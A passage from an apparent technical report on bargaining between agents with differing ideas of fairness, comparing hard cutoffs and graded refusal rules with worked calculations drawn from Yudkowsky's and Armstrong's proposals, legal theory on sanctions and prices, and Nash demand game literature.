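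A margin of just over 0.02 would have prevented this, but against a proposer who put the chance at 10%, the responder would need a margin of just over 0.11. The responder has to set its margin based on how likely proposers think it is to be unusually generous, as well as on how generous it actually is. Yudkowsky's version of the rule, with its margin of about 0.01, works well against proposers who know the responder's standard or sincerely hold a slightly different one, but poorly against strangers who calculate their best offer.

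### The same problem in law

Legislators also have to choose between punishing whoever crosses a line and charging by the amount of harm. The law professor Robert Cooter contrasted the two in his 1984 article "Prices and Sanctions" (summarised in the magazine *Regulation* in 1985 under the heading "The Carrot and the Stick"). A sanction is a penalty for doing something forbidden, and it starts abruptly at the line, however small the offence. A price is a payment for doing something permitted, and someone who wants a little more pays a little more. Cooter argues that people respond mainly to where the line is when they face a sanction, and to the size of the price when they face one.

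The unsure proposer behaves in the same way. Against a hard cutoff with d at 0.05, it demands 0.45. If the responder moved the whole range of possible lines by 0.01, the demand would also move by 0.01. But if the responder refused only 60% of the demands above its line, the proposer would still demand 0.45. The refusal rate couldn't fall much further without changing the demand, because a proposer who demands the entire pie and gets it 40% of the time already earns almost as much. Under a graded rule, the demand does depend on severity, falling from 0.517 to 0.500 when m rises from 0.5 to 1.

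Cooter recommends sanctions when officials know the best level of behaviour but can't measure the harm in each case, and prices when they can measure the harm but don't know the best level. A responder can easily measure how much it loses from each extra hundredth, but it may not have good reason to think its own standard is right. Cooter's test therefore favours the graded rule, since with m at 0 an error of 0.01 in f changes the chance of refusing a demand just above f by only about two percentage points, while under a hard cutoff the same error can turn certain acceptance into certain refusal.

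The closest match to the calculation above is Calfee and Craswell's (1985) model, in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, of how people behave when they don't know exactly what the law requires. In the model, a defendant profits from an activity that harms others. For example, a railway's sparks can set fire to neighbouring fields. The railway must choose how much risk to run before it learns how much a court will allow. Under "full" damages, a railway that exceeds the limit pays for all the harm, including harm it could have done lawfully. Under "incremental" damages, it pays only for the harm beyond what the limit allowed.

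Uncertainty has two opposite effects on the railway. The railway may not have to pay even when it runs too much risk, which tempts it to run more. But reducing the risk also lowers its chance of having to pay at all, which is a strong reason for caution if damages jump at the legal standard. Calfee and Craswell show that full damages can therefore lead to too much caution or too little, while incremental damages, which start from zero, can lead only to too little. Full damages can make the railway too careful even if the court is as likely to be too strict as too lenient. The unsure proposer, whose belief is also symmetrical, demands 0.45 under the cutoff and almost 0.55 under a graded rule with a tiny margin.

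Calfee and Craswell also calculate that, to correct the incentive under incremental damages, the court should divide the damages by the probability that a defendant who behaves optimally will be held liable. A probability of one half therefore gives a multiplier of 2. The rule for the margin is the same result in another form. Once a demand exceeds f, the proposer gains one unit from each extra unit it demands and loses 1 + m through additional refusals, so 1 + m is the multiplier. The median demand has an even chance of being too much, so the responder has to set 1 + m to 2 to make the proposer demand it. A margin of 0 corresponds to damages with no multiplier.

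Calfee and Craswell offer another remedy, which is to pay defendants who do less harm than the law allows. A responder could similarly hand back whatever it receives beyond its fair share. The proposer would then have no reason to raise its demand in case f was high, because it would get f anyway. With any positive margin, its best demand would be at the bottom of the range, the responder would return the difference, and both would end up with exactly what the responder thinks fair. Their main worry is that every defendant would have to come to court. That objection does not apply here because the responder already looks at every offer, but the proposer has to trust the responder to give the money back.

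The two rules also give the responder different reasons to be open about its standard. Baker and Raskolnikov argue in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* that greater uncertainty directly lowers a regulated firm's payoff, because it makes the regulator's disapproval more likely and the firm gains nothing from exceeding the requirements by a wide margin. This helps explain why large companies lobby for clearer rules and will accept stricter ones in exchange. The unsure proposer would also accept a stricter standard in exchange for a clearer one. With d at 0.05, it loses 0.05 on average from uncertainty about a hard cutoff and 0.025 from uncertainty about a graded rule with m at 1.

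A responder with a hard cutoff has no incentive to reveal its standard, since it gets 0.55 while the proposer is guessing and only 0.50, on average, once the proposer knows. A responder with a graded rule gains by revealing its standard unless the margin m is above about 2, assuming the proposer believes it. It would go from 0.475 to 0.50 when m is 1, and from 0.421 to 0.50 when m is 0.1.

### Which rule wins against which proposer

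A responder seldom knows what sort of proposer it will meet. The table compares the responder's expected share when gaps and uncertainty are both uniform, with d at 0.05. It also includes a lowered cutoff, under which the responder accepts demands up to 0.05 above what it thinks is fair. The calculating proposers all know which rule the responder uses, including any lowering of the cutoff, but only some know its standard of fairness.

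| Proposer | Cutoff at fair share | Lowered cutoff | Graded, m = 0.1 | Graded, m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere | 0.263 | 0.500 | 0.488 | 0.478 |
| Calculating, knows f | 0.500 | 0.450 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Calculating, unsure of f | 0.550 | 0.500 | 0.421 | 0.475 |

A cutoff at the fair share is best against calculating proposers who are unsure of f, but it does very badly against sincere ones. If the responder meets only those two kinds, a graded rule with m at 1 gives the responder more unless at least about three quarters of the proposers are calculating. If we count both sides' losses instead of only the responder's share, the graded rule is better until about 90% of the proposers are calculating.

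The best margin also depends on the mixture. Let q be the fraction of proposers who are calculating and unsure, with the rest sincere. For small d, the surplus lost is approximately

d[(1 − q)(1 + m)/2 + 2q/(1 + m)]

The first term is the loss from refusing honest offers, which grows with the margin. The second is the loss from inviting greedy offers, which shrinks as the margin grows. The total is smallest when 1 + m equals 2√(q/(1 − q)). The best margin is therefore 0 if one proposer in five is calculating, 1 if half are, and 3 if four in five are. If fewer than one in five are calculating, the responder should keep the margin as close to 0 as it safely can. A responder that cares only about its own share should be harsher, with a margin of about 2.5 when half the proposers are calculating.

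The lowered cutoff accepts every sincere offer, and a calculating proposer who is unsure of f still makes a safe offer, so the responder gets half from both. No graded rule in the table does as well against these two types of proposer combined. The lowered cutoff does worse against a proposer who knows the cutoff and takes 0.55 every time. In a mix of sincere and informed proposers, it gives the responder more than a graded rule with m at 0.1 only if fewer than about 19% are informed.

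The responder also has to know how far honest standards differ. If it lowers its cutoff by 0.05 but honest gaps run up to 0.08, it loses nearly 19% of its deals with sincere proposers, compared with 4% for a graded rule that starts at f with m at 0.1. The responder can combine the two rules by accepting everything up to 0.05 beyond its fair line and grading its refusals from there. This is the same as using the graded formula with f at 0.55, and in this example it would lose about 0.5% of those deals.

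An informed cheat would still take 0.55 under the combined rule, the same as under the lowered cutoff. But an unsure cheat would demand about 0.59, because a small margin encourages high demands wherever the grading starts. The responder would then expect 0.378 from the unsure cheat instead of 0.500, and raising the margin to 1 would increase this to only about 0.43. Leniency towards small gaps and a small margin each work well with honest partners, but a responder who adopts both needs to be fairly sure that most of its partners are honest.

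## What happens when both sides use a graded rule?

The proposer may also have a standard of fairness and a rule for defending it. If both sides use hard cutoffs, they get nothing whenever the shares they regard as fair add up to more than the whole pie. If both use graded rules, they can usually settle on a split that each considers a little worse than fair, and they lose less when their standards are closer together.

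### Turning down 11 and accepting 10

Yudkowsky's scheme in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* is meant for two agents of this kind. In the post's four-round Prisoner's Dilemma, full cooperation gives each agent 12 and failure to agree gives each 8. Suppose the first agent thinks 12 each is fair, while the second sincerely thinks 11 for the first and 13 for itself is fair. The first agent refuses this bargain, just as it would refuse one that gave it 9 and the second agent 14. The bargain is only slightly unfair and may be offered honestly, but accepting it would still reward skewed standards.

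The first agent would, however, accept (10, 11), even though it has just turned down 11. The second agent gets only 11 from this bargain and would have got 12 by agreeing to an even split, so it ends up a point worse off by insisting on more. The second agent can accept for the same reason, since by its standard the first agent deserved 11 and got only 10. Both still do better than the 8 they would get by refusing each other outright. Yudkowsky's general principle is that an agent may accept an unfair bargain if both sides do worse than they would under the bargain it considers fair.

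(The four rounds could not actually produce (11, 13), because the scores add up to 24 only if both agents cooperate every time. The numbers just illustrate the idea.)

To negotiate this way, each agent lists outcomes, starting with the one it considers fair. Each later outcome is more unfair to the agent but also worse for the other side. Yudkowsky's example begins (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98). Suppose the other agent thinks (98, 102) is fair and concedes at the same rate.

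| Step | First agent's list | Second agent's list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (100, 100) | (98, 102) |
| 2 | (98, 99) | (97, 100) |
| 3 | (96, 98) | (96, 98) |

The lists meet at the third step, where each agent has given up 4 points from its own idea of a fair score. If the standards were much further apart, the terms would become very lopsided before the lists met. In that case, Yudkowsky suggests that an agent might end its list well short of the fallback and take the fallback only as a last resort.

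### What a small gap costs

Let the slope, s, be how much the other side's share must fall for each unit an agent falls short of its own fair share. In both lists above, an agent that loses 2 requires the other to lose 1, so s is 0.5. The bargain of (10, 11) has the same slope.

The following calculation is this reference's own. Take a pie of 100, and suppose each side thinks it deserves 50 + g and the other deserves 50 − g. The gap between their standards is then 2g. If an agent ends up with v, it falls short of its fair share by 50 + g − v, so the most it will let the other have is

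(50 − g) − s(50 + g − v)

The two sides are in the same position, so the best outcome that both accept gives each of them v. Setting the limit equal to v gives

v = (50 − g) − s(50 + g − v)

v(1 − s) = 50(1 − s) − g(1 + s)

v = 50 − g(1 + s)/(1 − s)

The table shows what each side gets. Two agents with hard cutoffs at their fair shares would get nothing in any of these cases.

| Each side claims | s = 0 | s = 0.1 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.9 | Slope at which agreement is worth nothing |
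|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 (g = 1) | 49 | 48.8 | 47 | 31 | 0.96 |
| 52 (g = 2) | 48 | 47.6 | 44 | 12 | 0.92 |
| 55 (g = 5) | 45 | 43.9 | 35 | 0 | 0.82 |
| 60 (g = 10) | 40 | 37.8 | 20 | 0 | 0.67 |

Both sides lose little when the slope is gentle, but a steep slope destroys the agreement because each penalty leads the other side to impose another. When g is 2, each agent refuses to let the other have the last 4 units of its claim. At a slope of 0.9, losing those 4 units leads each agent to take another 3.6 from the other, which leads to another 3.24, and so on. Each side's losses add up to 4/(1 − 0.9), or 40, reducing its share from 52 to 12. At a slope of 1, the series never converges, and the two can agree only if their standards match exactly. The agreement is already worthless when the slope s reaches (50 − g)/(50 + g).

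The same reasoning works when the two claims are unequal. Each side falls short of its own claim by the gap divided by 1 − s. The two laboratories with 100 hours of machine time have a gap of 2, since the proposer claims 52 and the responder claims 50. With s at 0.1, each falls short by about 2.2 hours, so they get 49.8 and 47.8. With s at 0 they get 50 and 48 and leave the machine idle for two hours. (If they can't leave it idle, they can agree on roughly 51:49 and toss a weighted coin that cancels the deal 2% of the time.)

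When only the responder graded its refusals, with the margin m at 0, the proposer also expected 50 hours but the responder expected only 46.2, because randomly refusing a 52:48 split takes hours from both sides, while the joint scheme can take them from the proposer alone.

The joint scheme needs both agents to take part. If the proposer has a hard cutoff at 52 hours, it will reject the 50 that a graded responder is willing to let it have. The responder can still fall back on accepting 52:48 most of the time, provided the proposer considers only the terms of the deal and not the odds of acceptance.

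### Giving each side what the other thinks fair

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposed a simpler version in the comments on Yudkowsky's post, in which each agent gets whatever the other thinks it deserves. In the four-round example, the first agent gets 11 and the second gets 12, which is better for both than (10, 11). This is Yudkowsky's scheme with a slope of zero, and the surplus lost equals the gap. Armstrong argued that two agents can't do better if neither may have more than the other considers its fair share.

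In Armstrong's version, an agent can't gain by exaggerating, because its claim affects only what the other side gets. The proposing laboratory gets 50 hours whether it claims 52 or 70. But the responder gets 48 hours if the proposer claims 52 and 30 if it claims 70, so the responder's share depends entirely on a choice that makes no difference to the proposer.

Another commenter thought this was a fatal weakness, because an agent with no incentive to break a rule won't necessarily keep it, especially if its calculations or messages are noisy. A pirate, which breaks ties spitefully, would claim everything. The commenter also worried about "petty sadists", agents that put a small positive value on the other side's losses. Unlike a pirate, a sadist will keep the rule only if the penalty outweighs what it gains from those losses.

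If both sides use slope s, the formula gives a loss of s/(1 − s) for an agent that raises its claim by one unit and a loss of 1/(1 − s) for the other side. At a slope of 0.1, an agent that raises its claim by $1 loses 11 cents and the other side loses $1.11. The agent's loss is s times the other side's, so at this slope exaggerating out of spite is worthwhile only for an agent that would pay more than 10 cents to make the other lose a dollar.

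A slope is also useful against agents who aren't spiteful but hope to meet a pushover, like one of Yudkowsky's doves. Suppose one agent in a thousand would settle for 30 out of 100. With s at 0, all the others gain on average by claiming 70. When two of them meet, each gets 30 and they waste the other 40.

With a slope of 0.1, an agent that claims 70 still gains 20 from a pushover but loses about 2.2 when it meets anyone who claims 50. Exaggerating is worthwhile only if more than one partner in ten is a pushover or, in general, if the fraction of pushovers is greater than the slope, s. To deter exaggeration, the slope therefore has to be at least as large as the fraction of pushovers that other agents expect to meet.

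### How steep should the slope be?

An agent in an honest disagreement would like its own slope to be as gentle as possible. One reader extended Yudkowsky's lists to continuous curves and noticed that each agent could do better by flattening its own curve, which would lead both almost to Armstrong's outcome. If both laboratories use a slope of 0.5, the proposer gets 48 hours and the responder gets 46. If the responder alone drops its slope to 0, they get 50 and 47. The responder gains an hour, but the proposer no longer loses anything by exaggerating.

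The responder would gain even more by adopting the proposer's standard. It gets 46 hours if it claims 50 and both slopes are 0.5, but 48 if it agrees that 52:48 is fair. The scheme relies on the responder keeping its own standard anyway. Yudkowsky's reason for keeping it is that an agent with a looser idea of fairness will do worse, in expectation, against opponents who might exploit it. This matters for an agent with a reputation, or one whose code others can read, but much less in a single meeting between strangers.

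The commenter who raised the problem of pirates also described the penalties as "training wheels" for cooperation, and argued that the best slope should approach zero as agents come to understand each other. If agents can read each other's decision procedures perfectly, a vanishingly small penalty is enough to break the tie, and they end up close to Armstrong's outcome. They need larger penalties when they trust each other or their communications less.

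This reply deals well with noise and with pushovers, because an agent that can see it isn't facing a pushover can't expect to gain from a high claim. It doesn't deal with sadists, because an agent that would pay 5 cents to cost its partner a dollar will do so however well the two understand each other, unless the slope is above 0.05. Agents also have no common scale of utility, so they may find it hard to judge how spiteful a partner is.

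The same commenter conceded that using a slope when Armstrong's version is available looks like "pure blackmail", since an agent is threatening to waste value unless the other treats it well. The commenter would accept this blackmail because the other side loses nothing by complying. Armstrong's version also allows threats, because an agent that can lower the other's payoff without losing anything itself can threaten to do so. One reply was that every system has this problem. Even if a coin toss decides which agent dictates the outcome, each can promise to be a kinder dictator in exchange for the same promise.

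For agents that can't inspect each other, a slope of about 0.1 seems reasonable. It raises the surplus lost from 1 times the gap to about 1.22 times the gap, but it protects against mild spite and against a population in which up to a tenth are pushovers. A slope of 0.5 raises the loss to 3 times the gap. A margin m in the one-sided rule corresponds to a slope of roughly m/(2 + m) when the gap is small and the fair split is even, because for each unit of overdemanding the proposer loses m and the responder loses about 2 + m. So a slope of 0.1 is like a margin of about 0.22.

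### Why they can't simply share the waste

Once the laboratories have settled on 50 and 48 hours, they have two idle hours they could use. Armstrong noted that agents could still negotiate over such improvements, for example by each offering to move towards the middle if the other does too.

If they always split the waste evenly, though, the scheme stops working. The laboratories would end up with 51 and 49 hours. If the proposer had claimed 60, it would have got 50 hours and the responder 40, and splitting the ten idle hours would have brought them to 55 and 45. The proposer gains half an hour for every hour it adds to its claim. A steeper slope doesn't help, because it takes the same additional amount from both sides and the even split then gives it back. With a slope of 0.5, the same claim would first give them 40 and 30 hours, and splitting the 30 idle hours would again bring them to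 55 and 45.

A commenter suggested giving the waste to a third agent. Three agents would agree in advance that whenever two of them disagree about a division, each of the two gets what the other thinks is fair and the third gets whatever is left. Neither of the two would get any of the leftover by exaggerating, but the third would have a reason to bribe one of them to exaggerate. The commenter proposed slightly reducing payoffs or adding more agents to make bribery unprofitable. The arrangement fails if a deal involves everybody, since nobody remains to receive the leftover.

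A different approach guarantees each agent a minimum payoff without requiring the agents to agree on what is fair. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, study agents that act through programs that can read each other's code and renegotiate when their original plans would end badly. Under fairly mild assumptions about the agents' beliefs, each can secure at least its lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes, which are those where no agent can do better without another doing worse. Together, these lowest payoffs are called the Pareto meet minimum. Armstrong's version would give the same payoffs to two agents who each regard their own favourite efficient outcome as the fair one.

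In one of their examples, two AI assistants are scheduling a meeting for their principals. The first slot is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, the second slot is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its own principal's favourite slot, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. Renegotiating to the Pareto meet minimum gives them the third slot.

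The guarantee doesn't help the laboratories, because an efficient division could give one of them all 100 hours and the other none, so the guaranteed minimum is zero. It helps when failing to agree is worse than accepting the other side's terms, as when failure leads to war. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives the example of two sides that keep their original bargaining positions but agree to honour the result of a simulated war if the talks fail. The two approaches can also be combined. DiGiovanni and colleagues note that a bargaining solution published in 2022 under the pseudonym Diffractor builds on Yudkowsky's suggestion and uses the Pareto meet minimum as its disagreement point.

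### Fair sets

*Cooperative Oracles* formalizes Yudkowsky's proposal. It is part of a 2017 series of posts that Scott Garrabrant introduced as joint work with Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon. The players find the outcomes that are in everyone's fair set, so that nobody feels exploited. They then choose one where no switch to another of these outcomes would help one player without hurting another.

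This procedure would fail if the fair sets had nothing in common, so the post restricts which sets a player may have. Whatever the other players do, a player must have at least one response that it considers fair. Any random mixture of two fair responses must also be fair, and the fair responses must not change abruptly when the others change their behaviour slightly. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which economists use to prove that equilibria exist, then guarantees that at least one combination of actions lies in every player's fair set, so that each player is responding fairly to the rest.

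The post's examples use a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. Each player can cooperate with any probability. If both cooperate, each gets 1, and if neither does, each gets 0. In the first example, a player feels exploited if the other gets more than it does, so each is willing to cooperate with the same probability as the other, but no higher. Both therefore consider an outcome fair only if they cooperate with equal probability, and the best such outcome is for both to cooperate with certainty.

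In the second example, each player thinks it should cooperate only 90% of the time while the other always cooperates. That would give it 1.1 and the other 0.8. For each unit that it falls short of 1.1, it requires the other to get 0.1 less than 0.8. If both end up with v, then

v = 0.8 − 0.1(1.1 − v)

so v is 0.69/0.9, or about 0.77. Both players cooperate about 77% of the time. They lose nearly a quarter of what full cooperation would have given them, which is a lot, but they also disagree a lot, since each claims 0.3 more than the other will allow.

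Two players with hard cutoffs at 1.1 would get nothing, because the only outcome in both fair sets is for neither to cooperate. If one player cooperates at most 90% of the time, the other can reach 1.1 only by cooperating at most 70% of the time. The first must then cut its own cooperation to 30%, and at that point the second won't cooperate at all. The formal conditions permit such players, because never cooperating can always count as a fair response.

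If the slope s is above 8/11, or about 0.73, the conditions leave a player with no fair response to a partner that never cooperates. Even if the player also never cooperates, the partner gets 0, and the slope requires the partner to get less than that. At s = 8/11, v also reaches zero. A player with a steeper slope would have to add mutual refusal to its fair set as a special case, like the last resort at the end of Yudkowsky's list.

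Every outcome is either in a fair set or out of it. A reader asked whether the framework could handle degrees of fairness. The reply was that the closest thing would be for players to choose at random between different fair sets, with no obvious benefit. The rule is graded only because the edge of the set slopes, so a player can accept a worse outcome for itself if the other side gets less too.

A fair set also protects only the player who holds it. In the third example, the first player still won't cooperate more often than the second, but the second considers any outcome fair if it cooperates. The second player therefore always cooperates, and the first can cooperate with any probability. The procedure doesn't determine which of these outcomes they choose, and one of them gives the first player 2 and the second −1.

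## What does bargaining theory say about sharp and gradual breakdown?

Two agents with hard cutoffs get nothing whenever their claims add up to more than the pie. Game theorists have studied this situation since the 1950s in the Nash demand game. Players A and B each name a share of the pie, a and b, without knowing the other's choice. Each gets the share it named if a + b is at most 1, but both get nothing if the total is even slightly higher. Many theorists have since softened this penalty by gradually raising the risk of breakdown or gradually shrinking the payoffs. The players in all these models are calculating and care only about their own payoffs, so the results apply most directly to such players.

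### Why a sharp boundary allows any division

Suppose B demands 0.3. A's best reply is to demand 0.7, since a lower demand would leave part of the pie unclaimed and a higher one would leave A with nothing. B's best reply to 0.7 is 0.3, so this pair of demands is a Nash equilibrium. So is every other pair that adds to exactly 1, including 50:50 and 99:1. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) makes the same point about commitments. If one player could commit to holding out for a given share, the other could do no better than commit to the remainder.

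The game also has wasteful equilibria. If both players demand the whole pie, neither can gain by asking for less. Players can also randomise. In an example from Rasmusen (2020), *Back to Bargaining Basics*, two players each choose between demanding 0.3 and 0.7 of the pie. For this to be an equilibrium, each must choose 0.3 with probability 3/7, so that both demands earn 0.3 on average. Both players then demand 0.7 about a third of the time and get nothing. Together they expect 0.6 of the pie, so 40% is lost on average.

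A hard cutoff can therefore protect any division at all, but the theory so far gives no reason to expect one division over another.

### Nash's smoothing

In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1950) wanted to derive his bargaining solution both from axioms and from a model of the negotiation. The model centered on a demand game, whose many equilibria were an obstacle. In the version published in 1953, he proposed to "smooth" the game and see which equilibrium remained as the smoothing shrank to nothing, but he did not give a complete formal proof. *Nash Smoothing on the Test Bench* (Duman and Trockel, 2020) builds on a later formal treatment by Eric van Damme.

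Smoothing replaces the sharp boundary with a probability, h, that the two demands are compatible. This probability is 1 when a + b is at most 1, and falls continuously towards 0 as the total rises above 1. For example, the size of the pie might be uncertain, at least 1 but possibly a little larger, and the players would receive their demands only if it were large enough for both.

A now expects a × h. If A raises its demand slightly, it gains h for each extra unit but loses a times the resulting fall in h. Its best demand is the one at which these cancel. Writing h′ for the slope of h, which is negative, the first-order conditions for the two players are

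h + a·h′ = 0 and h + b·h′ = 0

Both players face the same h and the same h′, so a and b must be equal. At this point, a player who raises its demand by 1% lowers the chance of agreement by 1%. A graded rule with margin m = 0 produces the same trade-off at every demand above f, so the proposer is indifferent between those demands.

For a worked case, let T be the total a + b, and let the chance of compatibility above 1 be

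h = exp[−(T − 1)²/w]

where w sets how wide the uncertain zone is. The first-order conditions become a = b = w/[2(T − 1)]. Adding the two gives T(T − 1) = w, so

T = [1 + √(1 + 4w)]/2

If w is 0.01, T is about 1.01. Each player demands 0.505, and they fail to agree 1% of the time. As w shrinks, the demands approach 0.5 and the chance of failure approaches zero.

If the players value shares differently, the demands in the smoothed game approach the Nash solution instead of an even split. Suppose A's utility equals its share, but B's utility is the square root of its share, so B values each extra slice less than the one before. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two utilities, which here gives A two thirds and B one third.

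The exact shape of h matters more than this example suggests. Suppose the chance of compatibility falls in a straight line, from 1 when the total is 1 to 0 when the total is 1.1. A player with a share of 0.3 who asks for another 0.01 now has a one-in-ten chance of losing everything, which outweighs the possible gain. Only a player with less than 0.1 would gain by asking for more. Every exact division that gives both players at least 0.1 is therefore still an equilibrium. If the line is ten times steeper, the same is true of every exact division that gives both at least 0.01. Nash showed that his solution is the only division that has an equilibrium close to it under every smoothing method in a broad class. The game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa accepted the mathematics but wrote that "we fail to see why it is relevant".

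Duman and Trockel object instead that Nash's smoothing gives both players the same odds of receiving their demands. They show that smoothing with unequal odds can select any division that uses up the pie and gives both players something. For example, if A receives its demand with probability h² and B with probability h^(2/3), A's chances fall faster as the total demanded rises, and A gets a quarter of the pie. They conclude that the symmetric Nash solution is no more stable than the asymmetric ones. Smoothing leads to an even split only if breakdown is equally likely to hurt either player.

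### Errors and uncertainty about the other side

Critics also complained that Nash had tailored the smoothing to his game. In 1991, Hans Carlsson offered a more natural source of uncertainty, human error. In his model, a buyer and a seller each submit a price, and a random error of limited size alters each price. They trade if the buyer's altered price is at least as high as the seller's. Carlsson concluded that an equilibrium of this game approaches the Nash solution as the errors shrink.

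Van Essen (2014), in *A Simple Bargaining Model where Parties Make Errors*, argues that Carlsson's derivation is faulty. Because the errors are limited, the two ranges of possible prices may overlap in several ways, and each way requires a different formula for the expected payoff. Carlsson used one formula for all of them, and differentiated it without accounting for how the limits of the integrals move when a player changes its price. Van Essen advises scepticism about all of Carlsson's results. However, the criticism doesn't show that the conclusion is false, and it doesn't apply to an earlier sketch by Ken Binmore in which errors can be of any size.

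Van Essen then proves the conclusion for a simpler model. An object is worth 1 to the buyer and nothing to the seller, and an intermediary misreports each price by a random amount, uniformly distributed between −z and z. The seller receives its own reported price and the buyer pays its own, so any difference between them goes to neither. There is exactly one equilibrium in which trade is possible. (There are also equilibria in which both sides name prices so extreme that no error could produce a trade.) Solving Van Essen's conditions for the share that each side demands gives

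a = b = [1 − 4z + √(1 + 32z²)]/4

This approaches one half as z shrinks. If z is 0.05, each side demands about 0.46, leaving a gap of 0.08 to guard against errors. Trade still fails about 2% of the time, and each side expects to receive about 0.45 on average. The pair therefore loses a tenth of the pie to errors of up to 0.05, about four fifths of it because both sides demand less and the rest because trades fail. The proposer who was unsure of a responder's cutoff was similarly cautious and demanded 0.45.

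In *Robustness to Strategic Uncertainty in the Nash Demand Game*, Andersson, Argenton and Weibull (2018) assume that players make no mistakes but are each slightly unsure what the other will demand. They ask which equilibria the players' optimal demands can approach as this uncertainty shrinks to zero. If both players are equally unsure, the demands approach the Nash solution; otherwise, the less uncertain player gets the larger share.

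A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose A thinks B's demand could be up to 0.10 higher or lower than expected, B thinks A's could be off by only 0.05, and both treat all errors in their range as equally likely. Let A demand 0.50 and B demand 0.40, which leaves 0.10 unclaimed. A wants that full margin for safety, but B needs only half of it and raises its demand to 0.45. A then lowers its demand to 0.45 to restore its margin, and B moves up to 0.50. This continues until A has so little to lose that it would rather run some risk, which happens when A demands 0.15 and B demands 0.80. Uniform beliefs make the effect extreme, but it is consistent with the earlier finding that a responder with a hard cutoff does better while the proposer is guessing.

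### When the tougher side has more to lose

Rasmusen drops the demands altogether. In his model, the players choose how tough to be, and a tougher player gets a larger share if the talks succeed but makes them more likely to fail. In the basic example, A chooses toughness t and B chooses toughness u. A's share is t/(t + u), and the talks fail with probability (t + u)/12. A's expected payoff is then

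[1 − (t + u)/12] × t/(t + u) = t/(t + u) − t/12

Setting its slope to zero gives u/(t + u)² = 1/12, and B's condition is the same with t and u exchanged. Both players therefore choose a toughness of 3 and divide the pie evenly if the talks succeed. The talks fail half the time, so each player expects a quarter of the pie.

The division is even because the player with more has more to lose. Suppose A gets 60% and B gets 40%, and either could become a little tougher by accepting one more percentage point of risk of breakdown. That extra risk reduces A's expected share by 0.6% of the pie and B's by only 0.4%. If A has no reason to become tougher, B still does, so both can be satisfied with how tough they are only when their shares are equal. Rasmusen proves this for any symmetric model in which risk rises at a constant or increasing rate with toughness and a player's share rises at a constant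 or decreasing rate, with some further technical conditions.

The amount lost depends heavily on the shape of the risk. If the chance of failure is ((t + u)/12) raised to the power k, the talks fail in equilibrium with probability 1/(k + 1), which is 50% when k is 1, 17% when k is 5, and 1% when k is 99. When k is high, the risk is negligible at first and then rises very steeply, much like a hard boundary. Calculating players therefore lose most when the risk rises gradually, as did the proposers who were unsure of f and faced a graded rule with a small margin. Losses also grow with the number of players. Ten players with the basic risk function would fail to agree 90% of the time, because each mostly risks the others' shares.

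The usual model of bargaining over time has a much sharper penalty. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, the players take turns making offers, and each refusal shrinks the pie to a fraction δ of its value. Binmore and colleagues give the first proposer's share as 1/(1 + δ). With δ at 0.95, the proposer gets 0.513 and the responder accepts 0.487 at once. The responder has a hard cutoff and a selfish reason to keep to it, because refusing and making the next offer would also be worth 0.95 × 0.513 = 0.487. Rasmusen points out that the proposer in Rubinstein's model risks nothing by asking for more until it reaches the cutoff, while in his own model the risk starts immediately.

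Rasmusen also considers breakdowns that only postpone a deal. If the players discount at 5% per period, their toughness rises from 3 to about 4.9, and each round of talks fails about 82% of the time. Each player still expects about 0.41, up from 0.25, because a failed round loses them so little.

A fallback affects the split differently in each model. Suppose A can get 0.2 elsewhere if the talks fail. Splitting the remaining 0.8 evenly would give A 0.6 in total. In Rasmusen's model, A's share is 1/(2 − 0.2), or about 0.56. In Rubinstein's model, if delay reduces the payoffs very little, A gets about 0.5, because A would never carry out a threat to leave for 0.2. Two negotiators who had each learned a different model could therefore sincerely disagree about A's share by four to ten percentage points.

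Rasmusen's central assumptions are that toughness raises both a player's share and the risk of breakdown, and he acknowledges that his model doesn't explain why. He also finds that a player who dislikes risk more than its opponent chooses to be less tough and gets a smaller share.

### Penalties that a referee could impose

Other theorists have kept the simultaneous demands but changed what happens when they add up to more than the pie, which they usually describe as a dollar. Steven Brams and Alan Taylor gave a practical reason for gentler rules, asking "why threaten such punishment if the threat is likely to be empty". Rachmilevitch (2016) compares several alternatives in *Punishing greediness in Divide-the-dollar games*.

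Under Brams and Taylor's DD1 (1994), the player who demands less of a dollar receives that demand in full, and the other gets the rest. Players with equal demands split the dollar evenly. If both ask for more than half, each has a reason to ask for slightly less than the other, until both ask for exactly half. That is the only equilibrium if players can name any fraction. If they must use whole cents, there are several equilibria, but each player receives half in all of them. DD1's weakness is that tiny differences between very greedy players have large effects. For example, players who demand 0.98 and 0.99 receive 0.98 and 0.02.

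Nejat Anbarci's 2001 rule reduces both payoffs. Suppose A demands 0.60 and B demands 0.51. A's demand leaves B 0.40, which is 78% of what B asked for, so A gets 78% of its own demand, or 0.47. B's demand leaves A 0.49, which is 82% of what A asked for, so B gets 82% of its own demand, or 0.42. The remaining 0.11 goes to nobody. In general, if A demands a and B demands b, A receives a(1 − a)/b.

If B demands 0.5, A's payoff from asking for more than half is 2a(1 − a), which is highest at a = 0.5. Checking the other cases shows that 50:50 is the only equilibrium. But the penalty for small excesses is tiny. If A asks for 0.51, it loses 0.0002 and B loses 0.0098, about 50 times as much. A graded rule with a very small margin m has the same defect. In the example above, the greedier player also ends up with more than the other. Brams and Taylor wanted to rule this out when everybody asks for more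 than an equal share, and they required that the players together receive the whole dollar.

*Implementing equal division with an ultimatum threat* (Cetemen and Karagözoğlu, 2013) gives the players a second chance if their demands exceed the dollar. The player with the lower demand, or the winner of a coin toss if the demands are equal, proposes how much of the excess each must give up. If the other player refuses, both get nothing. A responder that cares only about money accepts any proposal, as in the ultimatum game, so the proposer makes the other player give up as much as possible. Each player therefore wants to make the lower demand, and in the only equilibrium both ask for half.

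This design fails against the agents this report is about. An agent whose cutoff is its fair share refuses an unfair proposal in the second stage, so the penalty is all-or-nothing again.

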